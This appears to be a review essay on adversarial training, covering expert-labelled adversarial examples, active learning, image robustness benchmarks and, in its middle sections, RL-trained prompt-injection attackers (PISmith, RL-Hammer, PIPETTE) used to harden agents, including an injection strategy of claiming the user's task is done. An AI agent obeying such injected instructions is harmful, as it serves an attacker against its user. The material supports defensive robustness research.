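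Small changes matter more in *Data Efficient Human Intention Prediction* (Liu and Liu, 2021), where a classifier predicts what a factory worker is about to do from about 0.3 seconds of wrist movement. A slight change in the path can mean a different intention. Liu and Liu call an attacked input a true adversary if it keeps the original's correct label and a false adversary if it does not. With the right labels, true adversaries make the model more robust and false ones show where the real boundary lies, but mixing the two up harms training.

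Their method, IADA, uses a verifier, a program that either finds a counterexample or proves that none exists. For each training example x₀, it looks for the closest input that changes the model's answer:

minimise ‖x₀ − x′‖∞ subject to ‖x₀ − x′‖∞ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x₀)

The standard attack looks for the highest loss within the budget, while IADA looks for the nearest point across the model's decision boundary. An expert labels that point if it is more than a set distance d from the original; otherwise it keeps the original's label. IADA keeps the expert-labelled points permanently and searches for new counterexamples around them, but it discards the automatically labelled points before each new search in case some labels are wrong. The distance d sets how much the method relies on the expert. If d is very large, IADA becomes similar to adversarial training, and if d is zero, the expert labels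 every point it finds.

In a test with workers assembling LEGO models, IADA reached 92.03% clean accuracy after 5,000 passes through the data, compared with 81.55% for ordinary training. This gap overstates IADA's advantage, because ordinary training had reached 85.92% after 1,000 passes and then overfitted. In a second test, which used camera images to predict whether a worker wanted a tool, clean accuracy was 90.93% with IADA and 86.53% with ordinary training. *IADA* also reports robustness on handwritten digits, where the average perturbation bound was 107.4% higher than with ordinary training. None of these comparisons separates the effect of the expert's labels from that of the extra data.

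Liu and Liu attribute the usual loss of clean accuracy in adversarial training mainly to mixing true and false adversaries. This may be right for wrist movements, but it is a weak explanation for photographs, because clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 also falls at perturbation budgets that almost never change an image's true class.

An expert can also judge how large a change each example can tolerate. Ning, Tao and colleagues, in *Improving Model Robustness by Adaptively Correcting Perturbation Levels with Active Queries*, point out that noise of a fixed strength may make one image unrecognisable but barely affect another. Their annotators see a series of increasingly noisy copies of an image and pick the noisiest one they can recognise. To decide which images to ask about, the method classifies 50 noisy copies of each. The current noise level is probably too high if the predictions vary widely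 and too low if they all agree.

They tested the method on random noise and other image corruptions, such as blur, but not on adversarial attacks. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the people's answers raised average accuracy from 79.59% to 82.02% for a method that had used one noise level throughout. For a method that had set each image's level from the model's own performance, accuracy rose from 71.15% to 83.33%, and clean accuracy from 86.42% to 94.75%. The large gain in the second case suggests that a model's performance is a poor guide to how much its training images can be changed. The same problem could arise with adversarial budgets, but Ning and colleagues leave that to future work.

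For jailbreaks, the judge that assesses each response acts somewhat like an oracle, because a rewritten prompt may no longer ask for anything harmful.

### Using attacks to save labels

Attacks can also help with active learning's original goal of choosing which examples to label. An example close to the model's decision boundary is often worth labelling, because a small change to the model could change its prediction for that example. The exact distance to the boundary is hard to compute in a deep network, but the smallest successful attack found gives an upper bound on it.

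Ducoffe and Precioso built an acquisition function, DFAL, on this idea. It runs an attack called DeepFool on each candidate image. DeepFool approximates the network as linear around the image, moves the image across the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the network's prediction changes. A person then labels the images that needed the smallest changes. Each label applies to both the original image and its attacked copy.

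With a small network on handwritten digits, DFAL needed 1,210 labels to roughly match the accuracy of training on all 60,000 images, while Core-set needed 1,810. On pictures of shoes and bags, Core-set needed fewer labels, 860 to DFAL's 1,070. DFAL was faster, taking 127 seconds to choose ten images from a pool of 800, while Core-set took at least 785.

Ducoffe and Precioso write that DFAL cannot corrupt the training set, since an adversarial example has the same label as its original by definition. However, DeepFool only guarantees that the model's answer changes. Assuming that the true label stays the same is fairly safe for the smallest changes to photographs, but would be riskier for data like the wrist movements.

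DFAL chooses images near the decision boundary and adds attacked copies of them. In *On Improving Deep Active Learning with Formal Verification*, Spiegelman, Amir and Katz (2025) tested this choice of images with and without the attacked copies, using very small networks on three image datasets. Accuracy, averaged over the labelling rounds and the datasets, was 63.3% with random selection, 63.9% with DFAL's choice of images alone, and 66.2% when the attacked copies were added. Most of the gain therefore came from training on attacked copies, which adversarial training also does.

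There is also a theoretical reason to expect boundary examples to help. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples for Efficient Active Learning in Machine Learning Classifiers*, consider a classifier that estimates η(x), the probability that an input x belongs to class 1, and answers 1 if the estimate is above one half. Its answer is right if the estimate's error is smaller than |η(x) − 1/2|. The estimate can be off by almost 0.4 where η is 0.9, but must be within 0.05 where η is 0.55, so the classifier needs more training examples there. They conclude from error bounds for nearest-neighbour classifiers and kernel methods that concentrating the training data around the boundary makes the classifier correct over a larger region.

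This argument supports active learning better than it supports adversarial training. It is about the true boundary between the classes, whereas an attack finds the current model's boundary. It also assumes that each example's label is drawn from the true probabilities at that point, as an oracle's would be. A copied label is not, and the error is likely to be worst near the true boundary.

### Does the choice of examples affect robustness?

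If adversarial training resembles active learning, its results should depend on which examples it uses as well as how many. Guo and colleagues tested this by combining the two methods. In each round, a selection rule picked unlabelled images, the researchers supplied their labels, and the network trained on PGD-attacked versions of all the images labelled so far. They compared eleven rules on four datasets, training 15,105 networks. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 2.35% to 63.85%, depending on the dataset, the rule and the round.

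In the final round, random selection gave a more robust model than any of the ten informed rules on every dataset and network. The table gives final robust accuracy for some of the rules, including DRE, a new rule designed afterwards. The last column is for adversarial training on the full dataset.

| Dataset | Labels used | Highest entropy | Random | DRE | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 5,000 of 60,000 | 51.9% | 63.9% | 67.7% | 76.2% |
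| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 6,000 of 60,000 | 18.7% | 31.9% | 33.8% | 34.1% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 10,000 of 50,000 | 21.6% | 28.2% | 29.8% | 35.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet18) | 25,000 of 50,000 | 32.0% | 37.4% | 38.7% | 42.7% |

With the same number of labels, robust accuracy differed by 5 to 13 points between images chosen by the entropy rule and images chosen at random. The number of images also mattered, since no rule matched training on the full dataset.

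Some of the informed rules did raise clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, DFAL's selection rule (without its attacked copies) reached 81.07% clean accuracy, compared with 75.29% for random selection. Its robust accuracy was slightly lower than random selection's, at 36.91% compared with 37.38%.

Guo and colleagues blame the informed rules' bias towards unusual images. They measured how far the entropy of the selected images differed from that of the whole pool. On the house numbers, a larger difference went with lower robustness, with an average correlation of −0.65 over the 18 rounds. This is only a correlation, but it fits the fact that a robust model has to resist attacks around easy images too, which a rule that picks only hard images leaves out.

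DRE follows from this explanation. It groups the pool by entropy and draws images at random from each group, so that the selected set has about the same mix as the pool. It beat random selection by 1.1 to 3.8 points in five of the six combinations of dataset and network, and fell 0.4 points short in the sixth. A small gain is to be expected, because a random draw already has roughly the same mix as the pool. As in active learning, then, the choice of examples matters, but active learning's usual rules for choosing them do not work for adversarial training.

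The choice of attacks around each image may also matter. Spiegelman and colleagues used a verifier called Marabou to add up to ten adversarial examples for every image that received a label. After finding each example, they excluded a small region around it so that the next search would not return it again. For comparison, they generated up to ten examples per image with FGSM, which can only move along one gradient direction. Each new example kept the label of its original image.

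They ran 20 rounds of labelling, with 50 new labels per round on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 1,000 on CIFAR-10. With random selection of the images, average clean accuracy over the rounds was:

| Dataset | No added examples | FGSM examples | Verifier examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 80.8% | 85.2% | 84.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 72.0% | 75.8% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 37.1% | 37.0% | 38.8% |

Spiegelman and colleagues suggest that the verifier's examples did better overall because they were more varied. The average distance between them, measured in the network's internal activations, was larger on all three datasets. But on one of these, MNIST, the FGSM examples gave higher accuracy. The sizes of the changes also differed, with FGSM using budgets of 0.05 to 0.1 and the verifier's search starting at 0.01. The FGSM examples may therefore have done worse on CIFAR-10 simply because their changes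 were too large.

The networks had a single hidden layer of 32 or 128 units, and each search with the verifier could take up to 30 minutes. The experiment measured only clean accuracy, so it is unknown whether the verifier's examples made the networks harder to attack.

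## Do more successful attacks make a more robust model?

Producing new prompt injections and trick questions for every training update takes too long, so developers, including some AI companies that harden their own agents, collect them in bulk and train on the collection. Several experiments have found that a smaller set of attacks, or one that succeeds less often, can produce a more robust model.

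### Two attackers and 560 tasks

In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran two automated attackers on the same 560 simulated tasks. Each task paired a user's goal with an attacker's goal, and the attacker had to write an injection that would make the agent carry out the attacker's goal. The researchers trained the agent on all the injections that worked, then tested it on different tasks with attacks not used in training.

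The two attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, are language models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. For each task, the attacker writes a group of injections. An injection earns a reward r of 1 if the agent carries out the attacker's task and 0 if it doesn't. The training method turns this reward into an advantage,

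A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation,

and makes injections with a positive advantage more likely. If one injection in a group of 16 works, its advantage is about 3.9, and each failure gets about −0.26. If none works, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group.

Strong defences block most injections, so the attacker has few successes to learn from. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, found that such an attacker overfits to its few early successes and writes ever more similar injections until it stops exploring. To counter this, while successes are rare, they give the attacker a bonus for less predictable wording and multiply the advantage of each success by up to about five. They designed PISmith to test defences, and it had a higher attack success rate than the seven other attacks they tried.

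He and colleagues trained two small agents, Qwen3-4B and Llama-8B, on each collection in two ways. With reinforcement learning, the agent earned a reward for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. With supervised fine-tuning, it learned to copy the actions it had taken on the same task without an injection. Each attack success rate below is the highest across three unseen attacks. Before training, Qwen3-4B completed 61.9% of clean tasks (ordinary tasks with no injection) and Llama-8B completed 40.2%.

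| Agent and attacker | Training tasks broken | Injections collected | Attack success after reinforcement learning | Attack success after fine-tuning | Clean tasks after reinforcement learning | Clean tasks after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% | 54.6% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% | 60.8% | 53.6% |
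| Llama-8B, RL-Hammer | 25.18% | 1,671 | 25.0% | 15.0% | 29.9% | 15.5% |
| Llama-8B, PISmith | 27.32% | 1,783 | 27.5% | 20.0% | 25.8% | 16.5% |

PISmith's attacks succeeded on more training tasks against both agents, but training on its injections produced the less robust agent in three of the four settings. The exception was Qwen3-4B after fine-tuning.

The test used 40 tasks, so each task is worth 2.5 percentage points. The gap between 47.5% and 27.5% is eight tasks, and chance could produce a gap that large roughly one time in ten. The other three gaps, including the exception, are one or two tasks each. He and colleagues also picked the 40 tasks because fixed attacks had already succeeded on them against the untrained Qwen3-4B, so the percentages don't estimate how often attacks would succeed on typical tasks. The experiment shows that breaking more training tasks doesn't guarantee a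 more robust agent, but it is too small to show that PISmith's injections are generally worse training data.

Every trained agent completed fewer clean tasks than before training. Fine-tuning always gave the lower attack success rate, but it also always reduced clean-task completion more. Some of this robustness may just be inactivity, since an agent that finishes only 15.5% of its user's tasks may not finish many of an attacker's either.

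### One strategy in many wordings

He and colleagues suspect mode collapse, in which a model that could produce many different outputs settles on a few. An attacker that finds one successful strategy, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, can earn its reward by rewording it for hundreds of tasks. Training on those injections may fix one weakness and leave the others.

Both attackers have safeguards against repetition, but these target wording. PISmith's bonus shrinks once successes become common, which may happen just as the attacker finds its first good strategy. RL-Hammer can reward injections for sharing few words or having different embeddings (vectors that represent a text's meaning). According to He and colleagues, its developers saw the attacker earn this reward by changing letter case or adding irrelevant text.

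Researchers have seen similar problems with jailbreaks. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) trains its attacker as a GFlowNet, which aims to produce each prompt with probability proportional to its reward. Two equally good prompts should then appear equally often, whereas an attacker that only maximises reward can keep using one of them. But Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) report in *Stable-GFlowNet* that GFlowNets can also collapse, and that the unstable rewards in this kind of attack speed this up.

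To test their explanation, He and colleagues needed to count strategies instead of wordings. They adapted a method from Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, who had developed it for jailbreaks. A language model reads each successful injection and explains how it diverts the agent, leaving out details of the task such as names and account numbers. Another model turns each explanation into a vector. The method then looks for a small dictionary of strategies that can be combined to reproduce all the vectors:

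min_(D,Γ) ½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁

The columns of X are the explanation vectors, and the 32 columns of D are the strategies. Γ records how much of each strategy goes into each explanation. The second term penalises large entries in Γ, so that each explanation uses only a few strategies.

To score a new injection, the method finds the five dictionary strategies that best reproduce its explanation. A language model then grades how fully those strategies explain the way the injection works. This explainability score runs from 0 for an unfamiliar strategy to 1 for one the dictionary covers completely. Rewording a known injection should barely change the score.

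He and colleagues built dictionaries from the attackers' successes at successive points in training and used them to score ChatInject, a test attack that imitates the formatting of a chat. The score with RL-Hammer's dictionaries levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-8B. With PISmith's, it stopped rising, or fell, after the first two dictionaries. Both attackers were therefore collecting more successes without covering more of what ChatInject does. The researchers didn't report scores for the other two test attacks, and they haven't checked the grading model against human judgement.

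### Rewarding new strategies

PIPETTE adds a coverage reward to the attacker's training:

coverage reward = r × (1 − explainability score)

A successful injection with a score of 0.9 earns 0.1, and one with a score of 0.1 earns 0.9. A failed injection earns nothing, so the attacker can't earn a reward by writing nonsense. Every 25 training steps, the method rebuilds the dictionary from the old strategies and any successful injections that scored below 0.5. Without these updates, the attacker could find one new strategy and keep repeating it. Keeping the old strategies in the dictionary prevents the attacker from cycling back to them.

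With this reward, the attacker broke 70.5% of the training tasks on Qwen3-4B and 41.1% on Llama-8B. Its explainability scores on ChatInject reached about 0.60 and 0.77. After the same reinforcement learning as before, the highest attack success rate was 20.0% on Qwen3-4B and 10.0% on Llama-8B. After fine-tuning, the highest rates were 2.5% and 5.0%. These were the lowest rates in each of the four settings.

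This fits the explanation but doesn't isolate the cause. PIPETTE's attacker also collected the most injections, 8,299 and 2,112, so its advantage could come partly from having more of them. He and colleagues acknowledge that the attackers also differed in how they sampled injections, and don't claim that poor coverage is the only reason for PISmith's result.

The second half of PIPETTE tries to train the agent without reducing its ordinary ability. The usual reward is zero both for an agent that obeys an injection and for one that ignores it but stops before finishing the user's task, so the reward doesn't distinguish between the two mistakes. PIPETTE first teaches the agent to check, before it acts, whether the latest data contains instructions and whether each planned action serves the user's request. It then rewards individual words, or pieces of words, that the agent would be more likely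 to produce if told to ignore the injection than if told to follow it. This comparison is possible because the developer knows exactly where the injection is during training.

On Qwen3-4B, training on the collected injections with only the usual reward lowered ChatInject's success rate from 46.2% to 3.6%, but it also lowered clean-task completion from 61.9% to 59.8%. The two additions lowered the success rate further, to 1.4%, and raised completion to 65.0%. Most of the reduction in ChatInject's success therefore came from training on the injections with the usual reward, while the additions mainly improved clean-task completion.

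Against five fixed attacks on AgentDojo, PIPETTE reduced average attack success from 33.3% to 0.5% on Qwen3-4B and from 13.5% to 0.4% on Llama-8B. But fixed attacks barely separate the trained defences. Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence that trains a model to prefer answers that serve the user, scored 0.8% on Llama-8B. Attacks that revise an injection after seeing how the agent responds separated them better. He and colleagues ran two on the 40 selected tasks, a tree search and a genetic search:

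| Agent | Defence | Tree search success | Genetic search success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-8B | PIPETTE | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Built-in training only | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% |

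SecOPD trains an agent to act as a teacher model would if the injection weren't there. On Qwen3.6-27B, the agent with PIPETTE was much harder to attack than the one with SecOPD, but it completed fewer of its users' tasks during the tree search (87.5% compared with 95.0%).

These searches made up to about 250 attempts per task, using a small attacker model whose instructions contained nothing specific to PIPETTE. They adapted to the agent's responses but not to the defence, so they fall short of a full adaptive attack. PIPETTE also goes through the loop only once, collecting all its injections from the original agent, so it can't find weaknesses that appear only after training. He and colleagues leave further rounds to future work and suspect that the trained agent may yield too few successful injections to start a second round.

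### Attacks written by people

Before automated attackers were common, researchers paid people to write examples that would fool a language model. These studies also tested whether the benefit of training on such examples extended to examples that nobody had written to fool a model.

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) describes three rounds of attack and retraining. The model read a passage and a statement and decided whether the statement followed from the passage, contradicted it, or neither. Workers wrote statements to fool the model, other people checked the labels of those that succeeded, and the researchers trained a new model on the results.

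Training on one round of attacks helped mainly against attacks from that round. A BERT model trained on the first round went from 0% to 44.2% on that round's test, but only from 28.9% to 32.6% on the second round's and from 28.8% to 29.3% on the third's. Random guessing would score 33%. Training on all three rounds raised accuracy to at least 46% on each. The accuracy of RoBERTa, a stronger model, changed by no more than half a point on two standard test sets. On separate stress tests, its accuracy rose from 62.1% to 80.6% on numerical reasoning but hardly changed on negation.

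Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, found a clearer drawback. They randomly assigned workers to write either ordinary questions about Wikipedia passages or questions meant to fool a model, with a bonus each time the model was fooled. They then built training sets of equal size from the questions that had fooled the model, a random sample of all the attempts to fool it, and the ordinary questions. The table shows how often RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer after training on each set, with BERT as the model that workers tried to fool.

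| Test questions | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on random attempts to fool BERT | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier questions written to fool RoBERTa | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| SQuAD (Wikipedia) | 60.0% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| NewsQA (news) | 33.8% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 35.6% | 40.4% | 41.3% |
| DROP (numerical reasoning) | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |

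Training on adversarial questions improved results on other adversarial tests, including DROP, which was also collected adversarially, but usually worsened them on non-adversarial tests. When the researchers trained BERT instead, ordinary questions gave significantly better results than adversarial ones on nine of twelve outside test sets.

Models trained on the questions that fooled BERT were usually worse than models trained on the random attempts. One likely reason is that the successful questions covered a narrower range of subjects. BERT was probably good at questions about dates, so workers trying to fool it wrote fewer of them. A comparison set of ordinary questions had 148 beginning with "when", the random attempts had 103, and the successful ones had 50. Similarly, Guo and colleagues' selection rules, which favoured unusual images, did worse than random selection.

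Nie and colleagues, by contrast, found that examples that fooled the model were much more useful than unchecked ones. Label errors may explain the difference, because a question also appears to fool a model when the worker has marked the wrong answer as correct. Nie and colleagues checked the labels of all the successful examples in this comparison, while Kaushik and colleagues had validators check only about a fifth of their questions.

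The number of rounds matters too. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, collected 20 rounds of statements about ten passages. One group of workers saw no model, a second tried to fool a fixed model, and a third tried to fool a model retrained after every round. Experts wrote the test statements without trying to fool any model.

Ordinary statements trained the best model for the first four rounds. By round 20, statements written against the retrained model trained the best one, which made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary statements and reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for people. Workers fooled the retrained model less and less often, while their success against the fixed model stayed roughly constant, so the better training set probably contained fewer successful attacks. It was also more varied,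 with more distinct word pairs and less similarity between statements. But the benefit appeared only on new statements about the same ten passages. On two outside test sets, all three kinds of training gave about the same accuracy.

Human attacks are expensive, so *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues, 2023) trained a language model to imitate them. The model learned from the first round of *Adversarial NLI* and wrote new examples in the same style. Adding these to the training data raised a BERT model's accuracy from 32.5% to 43.4% on the second round and from 29.4% to 39.9% on the third. When the generator learned from ordinary examples instead, accuracy reached only 33.7% and 33.5%. In a simpler version of the method, about 1,000 human attacks were enough to improve accuracy on both later rounds, but 500 were not.

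They also tried TextFooler, which replaces influential words with similar ones. Its correctly labelled examples fooled the model trained on the first round 98% of the time, compared with 88% for the imitations, yet training on TextFooler's output lowered accuracy on the second round to 27.9%. This may be partly because only 51% of TextFooler's examples had the right label, compared with 78% of the imitations. But another imitation method raised accuracy to 39.1% with only 39% of its labels correct. Training on the imitations reduced accuracy on the original, ordinary tasks. The researchers didn't ask people to attack the new models.

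### Which properties predict robustness?

An attack's success rate is a poor guide to its value as training data. The evidence covers human and automated attackers across several tasks and models. Correct labels probably help, but they don't reliably show which attack method is better.

It matters in some sense that training examples resemble future attacks, since imitating human attackers helped against later human attackers. Sinha and colleagues could not capture this resemblance with a standard measure of text similarity. By that measure, TextFooler's examples were closer to the second round than those of the simpler imitation method, even though the imitation method trained a better model. Updating the target also seems to help over many rounds, but Wallace and colleagues compared fixed and updated targets directly on only ten passages.

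The variety of attack strategies is a plausible predictor of robustness, and *Adversarial Déjà Vu* also reports that training on varied combinations of strategies protects against unseen jailbreaks. The evidence from PIPETTE is still weak, because its more varied collections were also larger. A better test would take two equal-sized sets of injections from one attacker's successes, one with few strategies and one with many, and train an agent on each.

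## What have image and malware classifiers gained and lost?

Adversarial training has been studied longest on image classifiers, where a shared test makes results from different years comparable. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the most robust model now classifies 73.7% of attacked test images correctly, up from 44.0% for the model that Mądry and colleagues introduced in 2017. Most of the gain came from more training images and more computation. Robust models still make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary models do, and kinds of attack that they weren't trained on often fool them.

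### From 44% to 74%

These entries on the RobustBench leaderboard were milestones up to 2021:

| Year | Main change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD training | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | TRADES | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled images | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | Extra images and a larger network | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2021 | Extra images and better augmentation (altered copies of training images) | 92.2% | 66.6% |

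For comparison, an ordinary network on the same leaderboard classifies 94.8% of clean images correctly and 0.0% of attacked ones.

The top six entries in April 2026 were:

| Rank | Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 million synthetic images, very large network | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2 | The first model with an extra processing step added after training | 93.60% | 73.10% |
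| 3 | 300 million synthetic images, smaller network | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| 4 | 50 million synthetic images, redesigned network | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 5 | 50 million synthetic images, standard network | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 6 | A robust network combined with an ordinary one | 95.19% | 69.71% |

The second entry scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but a stronger attack reduced its score.

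Progress on harder datasets has been slower. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, the leading RobustBench entry has 75.2% clean and 42.7% robust accuracy. On ImageNet, a large set of ordinary photographs, Croce and colleagues list a best robust accuracy of 59.7% against perturbations up to half the size allowed on CIFAR-10, with 78.6% clean accuracy.

In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), extra training images raised one network's robust accuracy from 57.1% to 65.9% and its clean accuracy from 85.3% to 91.1%. Network size mattered less. A much smaller network trained with extra images still reached 62.8% robust accuracy.

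CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers generated more with diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. The quality of the generated images matters as well as their number. A 2021 entry trained a mid-sized network on 100 million synthetic images and reached 63.4% robust accuracy. A 2023 entry reached 67.3% with the same type of network and only 20 million images from a better diffusion model. The two entries may also differ in other details of training.

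### A predicted ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tried to work out how far this approach could go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, using seven settings of image generator that ranged from poor to very good. They then fitted a formula for the loss on test images:

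L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights in the network and D is the number of training images. The other letters are constants fitted to the results, and B and E also depend on the quality of the images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that remains no matter how large they get.

The formula suggests increasing network size (N) and the amount of training data (D) at about the same rate. By that standard, the previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for its training data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million weights on more images. It reached 71.6% robust accuracy, compared with 70.7% for the larger network. Their largest run, on a mix of synthetic and original images, produced the current record holder.

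The formula predicts that further scaling will raise robust accuracy only to about 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Getting close to that limit would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips available at the time. The record model took a little over 10²¹, about a billionth as many.

The researchers examined the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best model to find out why the curve levels off below 100%. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify the attacked versions. Assuming people would classify all the other attacked images correctly, average human accuracy on the full test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. They judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed their original class. In 39% of these, the attack had produced what looked like an object of another class,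 and it misled most of the people in the same way as the network.

A budget of 8/255 can therefore be large enough to change an image's correct label when the attacked network is already robust. Woods and colleagues found the same effect with larger changes. A model that gives such an image its original label is arguably wrong, but the benchmark counts it as correct. Excluding the 727 images raises the record model's robust accuracy to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%.

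The match between the human estimate and the predicted ceiling may be partly a coincidence. The three people were all on the research team, and they misclassified some of the unaltered versions too, so the attacks don't explain all their errors. The attacks targeted the network, and nobody knows how well people would do against attacks optimised to fool humans. The 727 invalid images are good evidence that 100% is the wrong goal, but weaker evidence that the exact limit is 90%.

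The 2024 model was still first on Croce and colleagues' leaderboard in May 2026, and *VanillaBench*, from July 2026, found no models from after 2024 on it. This fits the prediction that further gains from scale would be too expensive. It could also mean researchers have moved on to other problems or stopped submitting models, so the pause is weak evidence about the ceiling.

### How much clean accuracy does robustness cost?

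*VanillaBench* measures the loss of clean accuracy by comparing 186 robust models from the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The comparisons include one with the best ordinary model for the same dataset and one with an ordinary model of the same architecture, using accuracy figures from published papers and model collections. For 94 of the robust models, no figure existed for the same architecture, so the benchmark used a related one. The last column below leaves out these 94 models.

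| Test | Robust models | Average gap to best ordinary model | Average gap to same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 98 | −12.0 points | −7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 points | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 38 | −29.5 points | −14.0 points |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 30 | −17.9 points | −8.5 points |

The gap to the best ordinary model includes both the loss from adversarial training and the benefits of newer architectures and larger training sets. The gap between models with the same architecture is a better estimate of that loss, though it is based on only ten models for CIFAR-100 and nine for the L2 test.

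The loss in clean accuracy has shrunk over time. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of new robust models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models under the L∞ budget average 93.7%, 5.9 points below the best ordinary model.

Even the same-architecture comparison can understate the loss in clean accuracy. The top robust CIFAR-10 model scores only 1.1 points below the leaderboard's ordinary network on clean images. But it is much larger and was trained on 300 million extra images, which would probably have helped an ordinary network too. A fair comparison would require training both kinds of model on the same images, but *VanillaBench* did not train any models of its own.

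### Is the trade-off inherent?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that some loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable, at least for some kinds of data. Their argument uses an artificial task with one strong feature and many weak ones. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, the strong feature equals y 95% of the time, and there are 100 weak features. Each weak feature has a mean of 0.3y and a standard deviation of 1, so a single one is a weak predictor of the label.

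Averaging the weak features gives a much better guess. The average is centred on 0.3y with a standard deviation of 0.1, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can change every feature by 0.6 can move each weak feature's mean from 0.3y to −0.3y, which makes the sign of the average wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because a change of 0.6 can't reverse the sign of a feature whose value is +1 or −1.

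The conflict affects every possible classifier for this task. After the attack, the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. If the strong feature is right with probability p and a classifier's clean error rate is δ, its robust accuracy can be at most

pδ / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. More training data doesn't help, since the limit holds even for a classifier built using the exact probabilities.

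Photographs may not resemble this task. On the leaderboard, extra images raised both the clean and the robust accuracy of the same network, which could not have happened if the 2020 network had already been at an inherent limit. This suggests that much of the loss on CIFAR-10 had another cause.

The evidence for changing the training method is less clear. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) attributes the tradeoff between accuracy and robustness to the usual definition of robustness, which requires a model to give the same output everywhere within the budget, even where the true probabilities change. Its largest model has 89.0% clean and 63.4% robust accuracy. An earlier entry with the same architecture and number of synthetic images has 88.5% and 64.2%, so the new definition seems to have raised clean accuracy slightly and lowered robust accuracy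 slightly.

In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) train one copy of the network on clean images and another on attacked images, each with its own settings. They keep a running average of the two copies' weights and periodically restart both copies from it. They report a better balance between clean and robust accuracy than earlier methods achieved, without a larger network.

The theoretical argument and the reply are compatible. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a trade-off can exist for the best possible classifier, while the leaderboard shows that actual classifiers had room to improve on both measures. We don't yet know how much of the remaining gap on photographs would remain with unlimited data. Some of it might, because training at 8/255 can also produce images that no longer match their labels, and Bartoldson and colleagues found preliminary evidence of this.

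### Robust overfitting

Extra images help so much partly because adversarial training overfits badly without them. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images throughout training, but peaks and then declines on the test images. Continuing ordinary training for too long usually does much less harm. This decline, called robust overfitting, differs from catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse of one-step training, in that it develops gradually and also occurs with multi-step attacks.

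The simplest remedy is to stop training early. The developer sets some images aside, attacks them at intervals during training, and keeps the version of the model that does best on them. Rice and colleagues found that models trained with plain PGD and early stopping were about as robust as those trained with most of the newer methods. The leaderboard scores are consistent with this, at 53.4% for their model and 53.1% for TRADES, although Rice and colleagues' network was twice as wide.

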